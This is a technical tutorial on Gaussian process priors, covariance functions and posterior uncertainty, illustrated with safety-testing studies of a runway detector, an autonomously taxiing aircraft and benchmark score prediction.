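# Gaussian process priors and covariance functions for quantifying uncertainty about safety-relevant learned models

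## What a Gaussian process prior is and how data update it

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Statisticians and engineers use one when they have measured an unknown function at a few inputs and need to estimate its values at others, and how far off each estimate might be. In machine learning safety, the unknown function is usually some aspect of a learned system's behaviour, such as how a robot responds to a command, how likely a neural network is to make an error in given conditions, or what score a language model gets on a question.

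Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, tested a neural network that locates the runway in images from an aircraft's front-facing camera during the approach to landing. The network fails when it misses a runway that is there. The team generated images in a flight simulator at chosen glide slope angles from 1 to 7 degrees and distances from the runway of 0.1 to 4 nautical miles. Each test covers only one of infinitely many combinations of angle and distance, so the results at the others have to be estimated. If the network found the runway at 3 degrees from both 1 and 2 miles away, most people would expect it to succeed at 1.5 miles, would be less sure about 3.5 miles, and would hardly want to guess about 6 degrees. A Gaussian process does this kind of reasoning mathematically, mainly by using a rule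 for how strongly the results at any two inputs are correlated.

A model's uncertainty estimate matters as much as its prediction. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, write that a system that can flag its own likely mistakes can help where it works without doing harm where it doesn't. They say this is hard because conditions in use differ from conditions in testing, as when a car trained on the roads of San Francisco is driven in snow in Boston. They also note that exact Bayesian inference (updating a probability distribution on evidence by the rules of probability) is computationally infeasible for modern neural networks, so people use approximations and lose the guarantees. With a Gaussian process and normally distributed noise, the update is exact and takes a few lines of linear algebra. But it is exact only given the prior, and most of the practical difficulty lies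 in choosing a prior that suits the real function.

### From two correlated numbers to a function

Take two unknown quantities, f₁ and f₂, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and with correlation ρ. One way to produce such a pair is to draw f₁, draw an independent standard normal number z, and set

f₂ = ρ f₁ + √(1 − ρ²) z.

If we measure f₁ and find the value a, the only unknown left in f₂ is z, so f₂ now has mean ρa and variance 1 − ρ². The measurement cuts the variance of f₂ from 1 to 0.19 if ρ is 0.9, but only to 0.99 if ρ is 0.1. Updating a Gaussian process is the same step with more variables.

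Waxman, Llorente and Djurić (2026), in *Sequential Inference for Gaussian Processes*, work through a case with four. They observe a signal without noise at times 0, 1 and 2.5 and want its value at time 2. They give the four values a joint normal distribution with mean zero, and let the covariance between the values at times t and t′ be exp(−(t − t′)²), so that it fades as the times move apart:

| | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 2.5 |
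|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0 | 1.000 | 0.368 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| t = 1 | 0.368 | 1.000 | 0.368 | 0.105 |
| t = 2 | 0.018 | 0.368 | 1.000 | 0.779 |
| t = 2.5 | 0.002 | 0.105 | 0.779 | 1.000 |

Given the three observations, the value at time 2 has mean −0.104 y(0) + 0.328 y(1) + 0.744 y(2.5) and variance 0.30 (standard deviation 0.55). The nearest observation, y(2.5), gets the largest weight. The weight on y(0) is negative because, for a fixed y(1), a lower value at time 0 means that the signal was climbing, and a climbing signal is likely to be higher at time 2.

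The rule exp(−(t − t′)²) gives a covariance for any two times, not only those four, and therefore a joint normal distribution for any finite list of times. The standard textbook, *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006), defines a Gaussian process as a collection of random variables such that any finite number of them are jointly normal. Here the random variables are the values of the function, one for each input. The chapter *Regression* explains that this definition implies a consistency property. Adding a fifth time to the list does not change the distribution of the other four, so one can compute with the inputs of interest and ignore the infinitely many others.

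We can visualize such a prior by choosing a fine grid of inputs, filling in the covariance matrix, drawing one random vector from the resulting normal distribution and plotting it. With the rule above, the plot is a smooth, wandering curve. A second draw gives a different curve of the same general character. Updating is like drawing an enormous number of these curves and discarding those that miss the observed points. The remaining curves are draws from the posterior. This would be far too slow in practice, but the formulas below give the same answer.

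### What the mean and covariance functions do

Two functions specify a Gaussian process completely. The mean function m(x) is the expected value at input x before any data come in. The covariance function k(x, x′), also called the kernel, is the prior covariance between the values at x and x′.

Many people set the mean function to zero. The posterior mean can still follow the data away from zero, but far from the data it returns to the prior mean, so zero should be a reasonable estimate there. Moss and colleagues model the log-odds of failure, where zero corresponds to a failure probability of one half, so an untested region of the input space counts as unknown instead of safe. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) estimates the scores of generative models on benchmarks. It can use the average score of earlier models on each question as the mean function, so the estimate for an untried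 question starts from that average.

The covariance function does more of the work. The most familiar choice is the squared exponential kernel,

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²).

The signal variance s² is the prior variance of the function at any single input. The length scale ℓ sets how quickly the correlation between two function values falls as their inputs move apart. The correlation is 0.61 at a distance of one length scale, 0.14 at two and 0.01 at three. The rule in the signal example is this kernel with a length scale of about 0.71. Other kernels give rougher or repeating functions. A kernel only has to be positive semi-definite, which means that no weighted sum of function values can have a negative variance.

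Textbooks describe Gaussian processes as non-parametric, meaning that they need not have a fixed, finite list of coefficients to estimate. The straight line f(x) = w₁ + w₂x, with independent standard normal priors on its two coefficients, is a Gaussian process that does have such a list. Its kernel is k(x, x′) = 1 + xx′. Two noiseless observations at different inputs determine both coefficients, so the posterior variance drops to zero at every input. In safety testing that would be alarming, because two tests near a 3-degree glide slope would produce complete certainty about 7 degrees. The squared exponential kernel, as Rasmussen and Williams explain, corresponds to a linear model with infinitely many basis functions. No finite set of observations can determine all their coefficients, so some uncertainty remains at untested inputs. The posterior mean (for a zero prior mean) is a weighted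 sum of kernel functions, one centred on each tested input, and it can take on more detail as tests accumulate. The length scale, signal variance and noise variance still have to be set. These are called hyperparameters, and practitioners usually fit them to data.

### The posterior formulas

Suppose someone tests a system at inputs x₁, …, xₙ and records results y₁, …, yₙ, each equal to the function's value plus independent normal noise with variance σ². The posterior is again a Gaussian process, with mean and covariance

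μₙ(x) = m(x) + c(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ (y − m)

kₙ(x, x′) = k(x, x′) − c(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ c(x′)

The mean formula is easiest to read from right to left. The vector y − m lists how far each result is from its prior mean. K is the n-by-n matrix of prior covariances between the function's values at the tested inputs. Adding σ²I, where I is the identity matrix, gives the covariance of the measured results. This changes only the diagonal because the noise in different tests is independent. Multiplying by the inverse of this matrix discounts overlapping information, so two tests at nearby inputs count for little more than one. The vector c(x) holds the prior covariances between the function's value at the new input x and its values at the tested inputs, and it weights each adjusted difference in proportion to the corresponding covariance.

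In the covariance formula, the first term is the prior covariance and the second is the part that the tests have removed. Setting x′ = x gives the posterior variance, whose square root is the posterior standard deviation. Computing the uncertainty of an average over many inputs, such as a benchmark score, also requires the covariances between different inputs, because errors at related inputs tend to have the same sign and so don't cancel. The posterior is also a Gaussian process, so it can serve as the prior for the next round of tests.

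In an example with one observation, the prior mean is zero, the kernel is squared exponential with signal variance 1 and length scale 1, and the observation is y = 1 at x = 0, without noise. The covariance between the function values at x = 0 and x = 1 is exp(−1/2) = 0.607. The matrix K is the number 1, so at x = 1 the posterior mean is 0.607 and the posterior variance is 1 − 0.607² = 0.632, a standard deviation of 0.80. At x = 3 the covariance with the observed point is exp(−9/2) = 0.011, so the posterior mean is 0.011 and the standard deviation stays close to its prior value of 1. If the observation has noise with variance 0.1, the 1 in the matrix becomes 1.1. The mean at x = 1 then falls to 0.607/1.1 = 0.55, and the standard deviation rises to √(1 − 0.368/1.1) = 0.82.

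| Input | Noise variance | Covariance with f(0) | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x = 1 | 0 | 0.607 | 0.607 | 0.80 |
| x = 3 | 0 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 1.00 |
| x = 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| x = 1 | 0.1 | 0.607 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| x = 3 | 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.010 | 1.00 |

The posterior standard deviation one length scale away from a perfect measurement is still four fifths of the prior standard deviation. Narrow bands therefore take many tests to produce, which people tend to forget when they see smooth Gaussian process plots. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) stress in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that the posterior variance is a pointwise measure, describing uncertainty at one input at a time, and a band meant to contain the whole function generally has to be wider.

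The posterior variance depends on where the tests were and how noisy they were, but not on their results y, which do not appear in the covariance formula. If the observation at x = 0 had been 5 instead of 1, the posterior mean at x = 1 would have been 3.03, but the standard deviation would still have been 0.80. In the four-variable example, observations of 1, 1 and 1 give an estimate of 0.97 at time 2, and observations of 1, −1 and 1 give 0.31, but the standard deviation is 0.55 in both cases.

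The width of the uncertainty band doesn't depend on the observed values, which is convenient for planning. Huang and colleagues choose the test questions that will most reduce the variance of an estimated score, and they can pick a whole batch in advance and run it in parallel. But the band also doesn't respond to surprising results, which is a weakness. Under this prior, an observation of 5 lies five standard deviations from its expected value, which is a good reason to suspect that the signal variance is wrong, yet the band around the next prediction is as narrow as if the observation had matched its expected value. Results affect the band only if someone refits the hyperparameters. Without a refit, erratic behaviour in one region doesn't widen the band, though a human tester would take it as a reason for caution.

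### Doubt that more data would remove, and noise that stays

The posterior standard deviation in the table measures uncertainty about the function f. The variance of a new measurement is the posterior variance of f plus the noise variance. At x = 1, in the noisy version of the example, the variance of f is 0.666 and that of a new measurement is 0.766. A hundred further tests at x = 1 would reduce the standard deviation of f there to about 0.03, but a new measurement would still have a standard deviation of 0.32, nearly all of it due to noise.

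The two parts are usually called epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the thing itself. Hüllermeier and Waegeman's survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) applies these terms to Gaussian processes, with the noise variance as the aleatoric part and the rest of the predictive variance as the epistemic part, whose size depends largely on the kernel. For example, Rasmussen and Williams generated data from a process with length scale 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, then fixed the length scale at the wrong value and refitted the other hyperparameters. With a length scale of 3, the estimated noise standard deviation rose to 0.89 because a slowly varying function could not follow the data and the remainder counted as noise. With a length scale of 0.3, it fell almost to zero. The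 same measurements can therefore be explained by a slowly varying system with a noisy sensor or a rapidly varying system with almost no sensor noise.

The division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on how the problem is defined. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty in classifiers, observes that measuring additional features and adding them to the input can reduce supposedly irreducible noise. If the weather varied between tests of the runway detector and nobody recorded it, its effect would appear as noise at a given angle and distance. With visibility as a third input, tests could measure that effect. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues more broadly that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for too many different concepts for a two-part scheme to represent.

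In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) proves the objection that matters most for safety testing. In the proof's example, all the training data come from one condition, where outcomes are fair coin flips, and the outcome in a second condition equals a hidden bit that has no influence on the first. No amount of data from the first condition changes the uncertainty about the second, but one observation from the second removes it. This uncertainty isn't noise, since someone who knew the bit would have none. Young therefore treats reducibility as depending on both the uncertainty and the kind of data one can collect.

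The small example above behaves similarly. Repeating the noisy test at x = 0 a hundred times lowers the standard deviation at x = 1 from 0.82 to 0.80, and no number of repeats will take it below 0.795. One noisy test at x = 1 lowers it to 0.29. In this case the posterior standard deviation correctly measures the remaining uncertainty, provided that the kernel is right. Young also constructs a Gaussian process version in which the kernel itself is uncertain. Two candidate kernels agree wherever data are collected but differ in amplitude at the input of interest. Data from the sampled region cannot distinguish them, and the posterior standard deviation computed with one kernel gives no sign that the other would have produced a different value.

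Real testing seldom excludes a condition altogether, but the problem shrinks slowly when the condition is rare. Young shows that if a fraction η of ordinary data falls in the informative condition, the doubt barely decreases until the number of samples reaches the order of 1/η. For a situation that arises on one flight in ten thousand, reducing the doubt takes roughly ten thousand recorded flights, or one deliberate test. This is a good argument for choosing test inputs instead of waiting for them to turn up.

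### Origins

Rasmussen and Williams trace the basic theory of Gaussian process prediction to Kolmogorov and Wiener in the 1940s, with related work by the Danish astronomer T. N. Thiele as early as 1880. The theory's first large practical use was in mining. In the early 1950s the South African engineer D. G. Krige noticed that blocks of ore selected for their rich samples were, on average, poorer than the samples had suggested. He corrected for this by averaging each block's sample grade with the grade of the whole deposit. The same kind of averaging pulls the observation of 1 back to an estimate of 0.91 in the noisy example. In the 1960s Georges Matheron generalised the correction by giving each sample its own weight, chosen to minimise the variance of the error. He named the method kriging, which is still its name in geostatistics.

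O'Hagan set out the general regression theory in 1978. In 1989 Sacks and colleagues applied it to computer experiments, where each simulation run takes a lot of computation and has no noise. Testing a neural network in a simulator today is similar. Williams and Rasmussen brought the method into machine learning in 1996, prompted by a connection between Gaussian processes and infinitely large neural networks. Their 2006 textbook includes an early example of learning for control, in which models predict the torque at one joint of a seven-joint robot arm from 21 measurements of position, velocity and acceleration. The Gaussian process had a squared error of 1.1% of the variance in the test data, compared with 7.5% for linear regression and 10.4% for a physics-based model of rigid bodies. The arm was light and hydraulic, which violated the physics-based model's assumptions. The comparison is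 also a little unfair to that model, because its parameters were fitted to a larger data set.

Safety researchers have since used these posteriors mainly to tune controllers, estimate failure rates and predict benchmark scores. Fiedler and colleagues study algorithms that tune a controller or a robot by trial while avoiding any setting whose performance might fall below a safety threshold. Moss and colleagues estimate how often the detector will miss the runway by combining a Gaussian process fitted to simulated landing approaches with a model of how often each kind of approach occurs. Huang and colleagues predict a generative model's average benchmark score from its answers to a small, deliberately chosen share of the questions.

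## Choosing what to model: the quantity, its inputs and the noise

The posterior formulas work for any function of any inputs, so the user has to decide which function to put the prior on. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2019) studies an unmanned aircraft that taxis by itself in a flight simulator. A camera on the wing films the runway, a neural network estimates from each image how far the nose wheel is from the centreline, and a conventional controller steers by that estimate. The paper models the error in the network's estimate, though it could have modelled the aircraft's true position or just whether the aircraft strayed too far from the centreline.

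### The whole behaviour or the error of a known model

Modelling an error makes use of whatever a good predictor already gets right. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, took this approach to simulations of physical systems. As *General Bayesian L2 calibration of mathematical models* (2021) explains, they put a Gaussian process prior on the bias function, the difference between the real system and its mathematical model. In symbols,

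y = a(x) + δ(x) + noise,

where a(x) is the known model's prediction and δ(x) is the unknown error. This is the same as modelling the whole behaviour with a(x) as the mean function. Engineers who learn a robot's dynamics often do this with textbook equations of motion as a(x).

Modelling only the known model's error, δ, gives narrower bands without extra tests. If that error is typically a tenth as large as the variation in the quantity itself, the prior on δ can be ten times narrower than a prior on the quantity, and the posterior band can shrink by the same factor. Someone without a decent model has to learn the whole behaviour.

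Far from the data, the prediction falls back on the existing model instead of on zero, as *Leveraging Prior Mean Models for Faster Bayesian Optimization of Particle Accelerators* (2024) illustrates. The drawback is that this is an improvement only if the existing model is still good there.

Software can also set the prior mean without the user noticing. *What do you Mean?* (2020), a study of mean functions in optimisation, points out that people commonly rescale their results to average zero and then use a zero mean function, which makes the average of the data the effective prior mean. Suppose that a system's safety margin averages 1.5 metres in testing and the prior standard deviation is 0.5 metres. Far from every test, a model with this average as its prior mean puts the probability of a negative margin at about 0.1%. With a prior mean of 0 metres, the probability would be 50%. No test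 supports either number, but someone who relies on the first could skip a test that they need. A pessimistic constant seems the better default for safety work, although the model will then treat some safe regions as unsafe until someone tests them. Another option is a linear trend with an uncertain slope, which makes the uncertainty band keep widening with distance from the data instead of levelling off.

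### A margin or a pass/fail result

In a sequel, *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) set a limit of 2 metres on the aircraft's distance from the centreline. A run that peaks at 0.1 metres and one that peaks at 1.9 metres both pass, with margins of 1.9 and 0.1 metres. Modelling the margins can reveal a trend towards the limit, before any run fails, that a list of passes would not show.

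If margins are normally distributed with a known standard deviation and the tester wants to estimate their mean, one pass/fail result carries a fraction φ(z)²/(p(1 − p)) of the information in one measured margin. Here p is the share of tests that pass, z is the point that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p, and φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z. *Transparent Meta-Analysis of Prospective Memory and Aging*, a psychology paper, gives the square root of this fraction as the factor by which scoring people as successes or failures shrinks a measured effect.

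| Share of tests that fail | Information in a pass/fail result, relative to a margin | Pass/fail tests needed to match 100 margins |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 157 |
| 1% | 7% | about 1,400 |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | about 8,800 |

So the safer the system, the more information a tester loses by recording only passes and failures. Recording margins also lets the tester apply a different limit without running new tests. The industrial partners in the taxiing project, for example, later asked for a second limit of 1.43 metres, which anyone with the recorded distances can check.

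The calculation assumes that failures are the tail of the same distribution as the ordinary margins. This is plausible for an aircraft drifting sideways, but less so for a network that usually finds the runway to within a few pixels and occasionally fails to detect it. For such a network, good margins are weak evidence about the rare failure, and there may be no natural margin to record. For similar reasons, Moss and colleagues designed their method mainly for pass/fail results, though it also accepts graded output. They tried both on one artificial problem, with 999 evaluations each. With graded output, the fitted model classified 99.98% of the input space correctly, compared with 99.84% for pass/fail output, but its estimate of the failure probability was further off (1.2% against 0.1%). The runs assumed different operating distributions, so the comparison is inconclusive.

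### Which conditions become inputs

The taxiing network receives images of 360 by 200 pixels in three colours, or 216,000 numbers each. An ordinary kernel on raw pixels depends on how much the pixel values differ, so a slight change in brightness across the frame could put two views of the same spot further apart than a movement of the aircraft would. With only a few hundred tests, almost every new image would also be far from all the tested images.

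Moss and colleagues avoid this by using glide slope angle and distance as the inputs instead of pixels. Engineers can also read the resulting failure regions directly. But these two inputs don't fully determine the image, and the paper lists roll angle, time of day, weather and the choice of runway as possible additional inputs.

The effect of leaving a condition out of the inputs depends on how that condition varied during testing. Suppose the taxiing network's position error is 0.3 metres in clear weather and 1.5 metres in fog, and the Gaussian process modelling that error has no input for weather. If half the tests at each location happen in fog, the results scatter around 0.9 metres with a standard deviation of 0.6, and the model treats the scatter as noise. A hundred repeats will determine the average to within about 0.06 metres, but that average is only relevant if half of real operations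 are in fog. If all the tests happen in clear weather, there is no scatter, and the model predicts an error of 0.3 metres with very little uncertainty, which is 1.2 metres too low in fog. If only the tests at one end of the runway happen in fog, the model attributes the effect of the fog to location.

The all-clear case is the most dangerous because the data contain no sign of the problem. If adding another input is impractical, a tester can at least vary the omitted condition at random, with the frequencies expected in use, so that its effect appears as noise instead of a hidden bias. Recording the condition crudely helps only partly. *Discretizing continuous variables in nutrition and obesity research* notes that cutting a predictor into categories treats different values as equal and so adds measurement error. Recording visibility only as "fog" or "no fog" would add this kind of error.

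### Working with pass/fail results

Sometimes pass or fail is all there is. The standard treatment keeps a Gaussian process f that can take any real value and converts it to a probability with an S-shaped link function. *Mixed Likelihood Variational Gaussian Processes* (2025) uses

P(pass at x) = Φ(f(x)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Each result is then a Bernoulli variable, a coin flip with that probability. At a single input with a standard normal prior on f, all pass probabilities from 0 to 1 are equally likely at first. One pass raises the expected pass probability from 1/2 to 2/3, and ten passes in a row raise it to 11/12, which seems about right for ten tests.

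Each result multiplies the prior by an S-shaped curve instead of a bell-shaped one, so the posterior is no longer normal and the exact formulas don't apply. People therefore approximate it with a normal distribution. Laplace's method fits one at the posterior's peak, variational inference searches for the one that diverges least from the posterior, and expectation propagation replaces the S-shaped curves with bell-shaped ones, one at a time. All three take more computation than ordinary regression.

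*Dirichlet-based Gaussian Processes for Large-scale Calibrated Classification* (Milios et al., 2018) transforms the labels instead. It uses one Gaussian process for "pass" and another for "fail", and turns each test into a noisy measurement of both. The observed outcome gets a count of α = 1 + α_ε and the other outcome a count of α = α_ε, where α_ε is a small positive number. The resulting distributions are approximated on a logarithmic scale, which gives each measurement a noise variance of log(1 + 1/α) and a value of log α minus half that variance. With α_ε = 0.01, a pass becomes a measurement of −0.33 with variance 0.69 for the "pass" function, and of −6.9 with variance 4.6 for the "fail" function. Exact Gaussian process regression on these measurements then gives the posterior for both functions. To get probabilities, one draws values of both functions from the posterior, exponentiates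 them, divides each by their sum and averages over the draws.

The choice of α_ε matters because, as *On the Brittleness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Gaussian Process Hyperparameter Optimization* (2026) puts it, α_ε sets how much certainty each label carries. Milios and colleagues warn against choosing it by marginal likelihood, which tends to be higher for large values simply because they bring the two targets closer and make them easier to fit.

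Moss and colleagues use a simpler transformation: they move each 0 or 1 slightly towards one half, take its log-odds and fit those values without noise. This suits a fixed network in a deterministic simulator, where the same input always gives the same result. A predicted failure probability of one half then means that the result at that input is unknown, whereas for a random system it could mean that half of all attempts fail. Noise-free fitting would be wrong for a random system because one lucky pass would look like proof that the system always passes on that input.

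The crudest way to model pass/fail results is ordinary regression on the numbers 0 and 1. It is fast, and Milios and colleagues note that with unlimited data the least-squares fit converges to the true probabilities. With limited data, it can predict probabilities below 0 or above 1. It also assumes constant noise, though the variance of a pass/fail result is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. Platt scaling can repair the probabilities by passing the predictions through an S-curve fitted to held-out data, but this leaves fewer tests for fitting the regression.

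On nine data sets with about 11,000 to 4 million training examples, Milios and colleagues found the Bernoulli treatment generally more accurate than plain regression, with transformed labels usually in between. The Bernoulli and transformed-label models were both well calibrated without further correction, and the transformed-label models were far faster. Williams, Tetali and colleagues (2026) report results more favourable to transformation in *Simplex-to-Euclidean Bijection for Conjugate and Calibrated Multiclass Gaussian Process Classification*. The Dirichlet method and a new transformation of their own were better calibrated than the approximate methods they tried. But on one data set of brain recordings, *Likelihood approximations via Gaussian approximate inference* (2024) reports that the original Dirichlet transformation had a lower error rate than a variational alternative (16% against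 23%) but a higher calibration error (0.09 against 0.01).

With only a few hundred safety tests, speed matters little, so the Bernoulli treatment is the natural starting point. Transformed labels make more sense when the model must be refitted after every test or the data set is large. Plain regression is good enough for ranking which inputs look worst, but its raw output shouldn't go into a safety claim as a probability.

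### Noise that changes with the input

The noise in measured margins can also vary with conditions. Suppose the aircraft's average distance from the centreline is 1 metre in all weather, with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres in clear conditions and 0.8 metres in fog. Fitting a model with a single noise level to equal numbers of tests in each condition would give a standard deviation of about 0.58 metres. The model's predicted chance of exceeding 2 metres would be about 4% in both conditions, but the true chance is about 11% in fog and practically zero in clear weather.

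The remedy is to replace σ²I in the posterior formulas with a diagonal matrix that has a separate variance for each test. *Staying on Track* (2025) compares ways to do this. Stochastic kriging uses known variances or estimates them from repeated tests at the same input. A heteroskedastic Gaussian process (one with varying noise) infers the variance as a second unknown function. *Fully Bayesian Sequential Design for Heteroscedastic Stochastic Simulations* (2025), for example, puts a second Gaussian process on the logarithm of the variance, which keeps the variance positive. A quantile Gaussian process models a chosen percentile of the results directly, which is useful when the noise isn't normal and only the bad tail matters.

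Repeating tests at the same input helps to separate noise from real variation in the function, and it also saves computation. *Practical heteroskedastic Gaussian process modeling for large simulation experiments* (Binois, Gramacy and Ludkovski, 2016) shows how to do the exact calculation using matrices sized by the number of distinct inputs. Fifty repeats at each of 100 inputs then need a 100-by-100 matrix instead of a 5,000-by-5,000 one. But repeats leave fewer tests for new inputs, so *Replication or exploration?* (Binois, Huang and colleagues, 2017) develops a lookahead procedure for choosing, after each run, whether to repeat an old input or try a new one.

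### What the taxiing study found

Asaadi and colleagues wanted an assurance measure, a probability distribution that expresses how much confidence a component deserves. They modeled the difference between the network's estimated position and the true position, which the simulator provides, as a zero-mean Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel. The inputs were features from the network's first fully connected layer, compressed with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which data vary most.

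The network had been trained on images from a clear noon. The team ran it on 5,600 images from clear and overcast noons, and used clustering to pick 600 varied examples for fitting the Gaussian process. On the remaining noon images, 68% of the actual errors fell within one predicted standard deviation of the predicted error and 91% within two. A normal distribution would give 68% and 95%, so errors more than two standard deviations from the prediction were nearly twice as common as expected. The team judged the model reasonably accurate in these conditions.

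The results were less even than the average suggests. In one clear-noon sequence of about 1,200 images, the model was very uncertain about the first 350 or so, and even its wide band missed some of the actual errors. The team suspected that the 600 examples included too few from those conditions. The predicted standard deviations were noticeably higher in fog at noon and in clear weather at 6 p.m. The team proposed using such a rise as an alarm that the aircraft has left familiar conditions, but said the idea needed more study.

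The alarm detects unfamiliar images rather than errors. The posterior standard deviation doesn't depend on the observed errors, so it would rise in fog even if the network made no errors, and would stay low for a dangerous image whose compressed features looked ordinary. The team acknowledged that very different images can have similar features and that the compression may discard something important. The network always gives the same output for the same image, but two images with identical compressed features can have different errors, and the published formulas have no noise term to account for this.

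Because the prior mean is zero, far from the examples the model predicts that the network is right on average, with a spread equal to the prior standard deviation. If that standard deviation comes from errors at noon, even the widest possible band in fog is based on how wrong the network was at noon. The reported coverage figures are only for clear and overcast noons, so they can't show whether the band is wide enough in fog.

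If a required accuracy were specified, the model could give the probability that the network meets it on a particular image. The project had no such requirement, so the team reported the error distribution itself. They did not claim that the aircraft would stay near the centreline. The 2020 paper explains that the aircraft can break the 2-metre limit even when the network estimates its position accurately, for instance because the controller responds badly.

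For that system-level question, the 2020 paper models how the aircraft's position changes over time. The team first used their Gaussian process to interpret images, but it needed too much computation, so they replaced it with 280 decision trees. The new model treated taxiing as unsafe when it assigned at least a 30% probability to the aircraft being outside the limit. In one overcast test, it detected 99% of the actual violations, compared with 1% for the network's own estimates, but wrongly flagged 20% of the acceptable positions.

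## Choosing a covariance function for numerical inputs

The taxiing study used a squared exponential kernel, as most Gaussian process studies do. *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the customary choice for learning how a machine moves, because it can approximate any continuous function. But a close approximation can require a lot of data, and safety testers seldom have much. With few tests, the kernel largely determines the width of the uncertainty band between them. Halfway between two noise-free measurements, two standard kernels with the same length scale can give standard deviations that differ by a factor of four. Duvenaud's *The Kernel Cookbook* points out that two well-known software packages deliberately have no default kernel, because the choice determines almost everything about how the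 model generalises, and the user knows the problem best.

### What makes a kernel valid

Correlations that an engineer chooses separately for each pair of test conditions can be impossible together, even if each looks reasonable. Suppose conditions A and B seem very alike, so the engineer gives the function's values there a correlation of 0.9. B and C also get 0.9, while A and C seem unrelated and get 0. No three random quantities can have these correlations. If each had variance 1, f(A) − f(B) + f(C) would have a variance of 3 − 1.8 − 1.8 = −0.6. After noiseless tests at A and C, the posterior variance at B would also be negative, at 1 − 0.81 − 0.81 = −0.62.

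A valid kernel is symmetric and satisfies

Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≥ 0

for every finite list of inputs and every choice of weights w. The left side is the variance of a weighted sum of function values, so it can't be negative. Equivalently, every covariance matrix that the kernel generates is positive semi-definite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalues. One bad matrix is enough to rule a formula out, but no number of good ones proves it valid, so people generally start from kernels that someone has already proved valid. Rasmussen and Williams mention one popular proposal, tanh(a + b x·x′), that is never positive semi-definite.

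A common mistake with angular inputs, such as a vehicle's heading, is to use the angle between two headings as the distance in the squared exponential kernel. With unit variance and a length scale of 2 radians, headings 90 degrees apart have a correlation of 0.73 and opposite headings 0.29. The sum of the function's values at north and south minus those at east and west would then have an impossible variance of −0.71. *The Gaussian kernel on the circle and spaces that admit isometric embeddings* (Da Costa, Mostajeran and Ortega, 2023) proves that no length scale makes this kernel valid on a circle. The kernel is also invalid on a sphere, so it cannot be used with great-circle distances between places on Earth.

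The error can go unnoticed at first. With a length scale of 1 radian, the same four headings give a valid covariance matrix, and the negative variance appears only with a finer set of headings. Da Costa and colleagues therefore advise particular care where new data keep arriving. The remedy is to replace the heading θ with the two inputs cos θ and sin θ and use the straight-line distance between the resulting points.

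The sum and product of two valid kernels are also valid. Multiplying a valid kernel k(x, x′) by a(x)a(x′) gives another valid kernel for any function a, because it only rescales the random function by a(x).

### The standard kernels

In the table, r is the distance between x and x′, ℓ is the length scale, and the signal variance is 1 except in the linear kernel.

| Kernel | Formula | Functions that are likely under it | A case that suits it |
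|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential | exp(−r²/2ℓ²) | Very smooth curves, with derivatives of every order | Torque from gravity on a robot joint as its angle changes |
| Matérn 5/2 | (1 + √5 r/ℓ + 5r²/3ℓ²) exp(−√5 r/ℓ) | Curves with a slope and a curvature everywhere | The path of a vehicle under gently varying forces |
| Matérn 3/2 | (1 + √3 r/ℓ) exp(−√3 r/ℓ) | Curves with a slope everywhere, but an erratic one | The position of a drone in gusty wind |
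| Matérn 1/2 | exp(−r/ℓ) | Unbroken but jagged curves, with no slope anywhere | The velocity of that drone |
| Rational quadratic | (1 + r²/2αℓ²)^(−α) | Smooth curves with both long and short wiggles | A sensor error with slow drift and faster swings |
| Periodic | exp(−2 sin²(πr/p)/ℓ²) | Curves that repeat exactly with period p | The effect of heading or time of day |
| Linear | b² + v²(x − c)(x′ − c) | Straight lines | A sensor error that grows in proportion to temperature |

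The rational quadratic kernel is equivalent to adding up many squared exponential kernels with different length scales. A small α gives long and short scales more equal weight, and as α grows the kernel approaches a single squared exponential.

The periodic and linear kernels are risky on their own because their extrapolations have so little uncertainty. Under a periodic kernel with a period of one day, one full day of noiseless data determines the function for all time. Multiplying by a squared exponential kernel with a length scale of 30 days lets the daily pattern change slowly. Function values at the same hour then have a correlation of 0.61 when they are 30 days apart and 0.01 when they are 90 days apart. People usually add the linear kernel to another kernel, which gives a trend with an uncertain slope and local departures from that trend.

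### Smoothness and the width of the band

The squared exponential and Matérn kernels imply quite different uncertainty, even though they look similar on a plot. The length scale and prior standard deviation are both 1, and the last column gives the posterior standard deviation halfway between two noiseless tests one length scale apart.

| Kernel | Correlation at distance 0.1 | At distance 1 | At distance 2 | Standard deviation halfway between tests |
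|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential | 0.995 | 0.607 | 0.135 | 0.17 |
| Matérn 5/2 | 0.992 | 0.524 | 0.139 | 0.31 |
| Matérn 3/2 | 0.987 | 0.483 | 0.140 | 0.41 |
| Matérn 1/2 | 0.905 | 0.368 | 0.135 | 0.68 |
| Rational quadratic, α = 1 | 0.995 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.23 |

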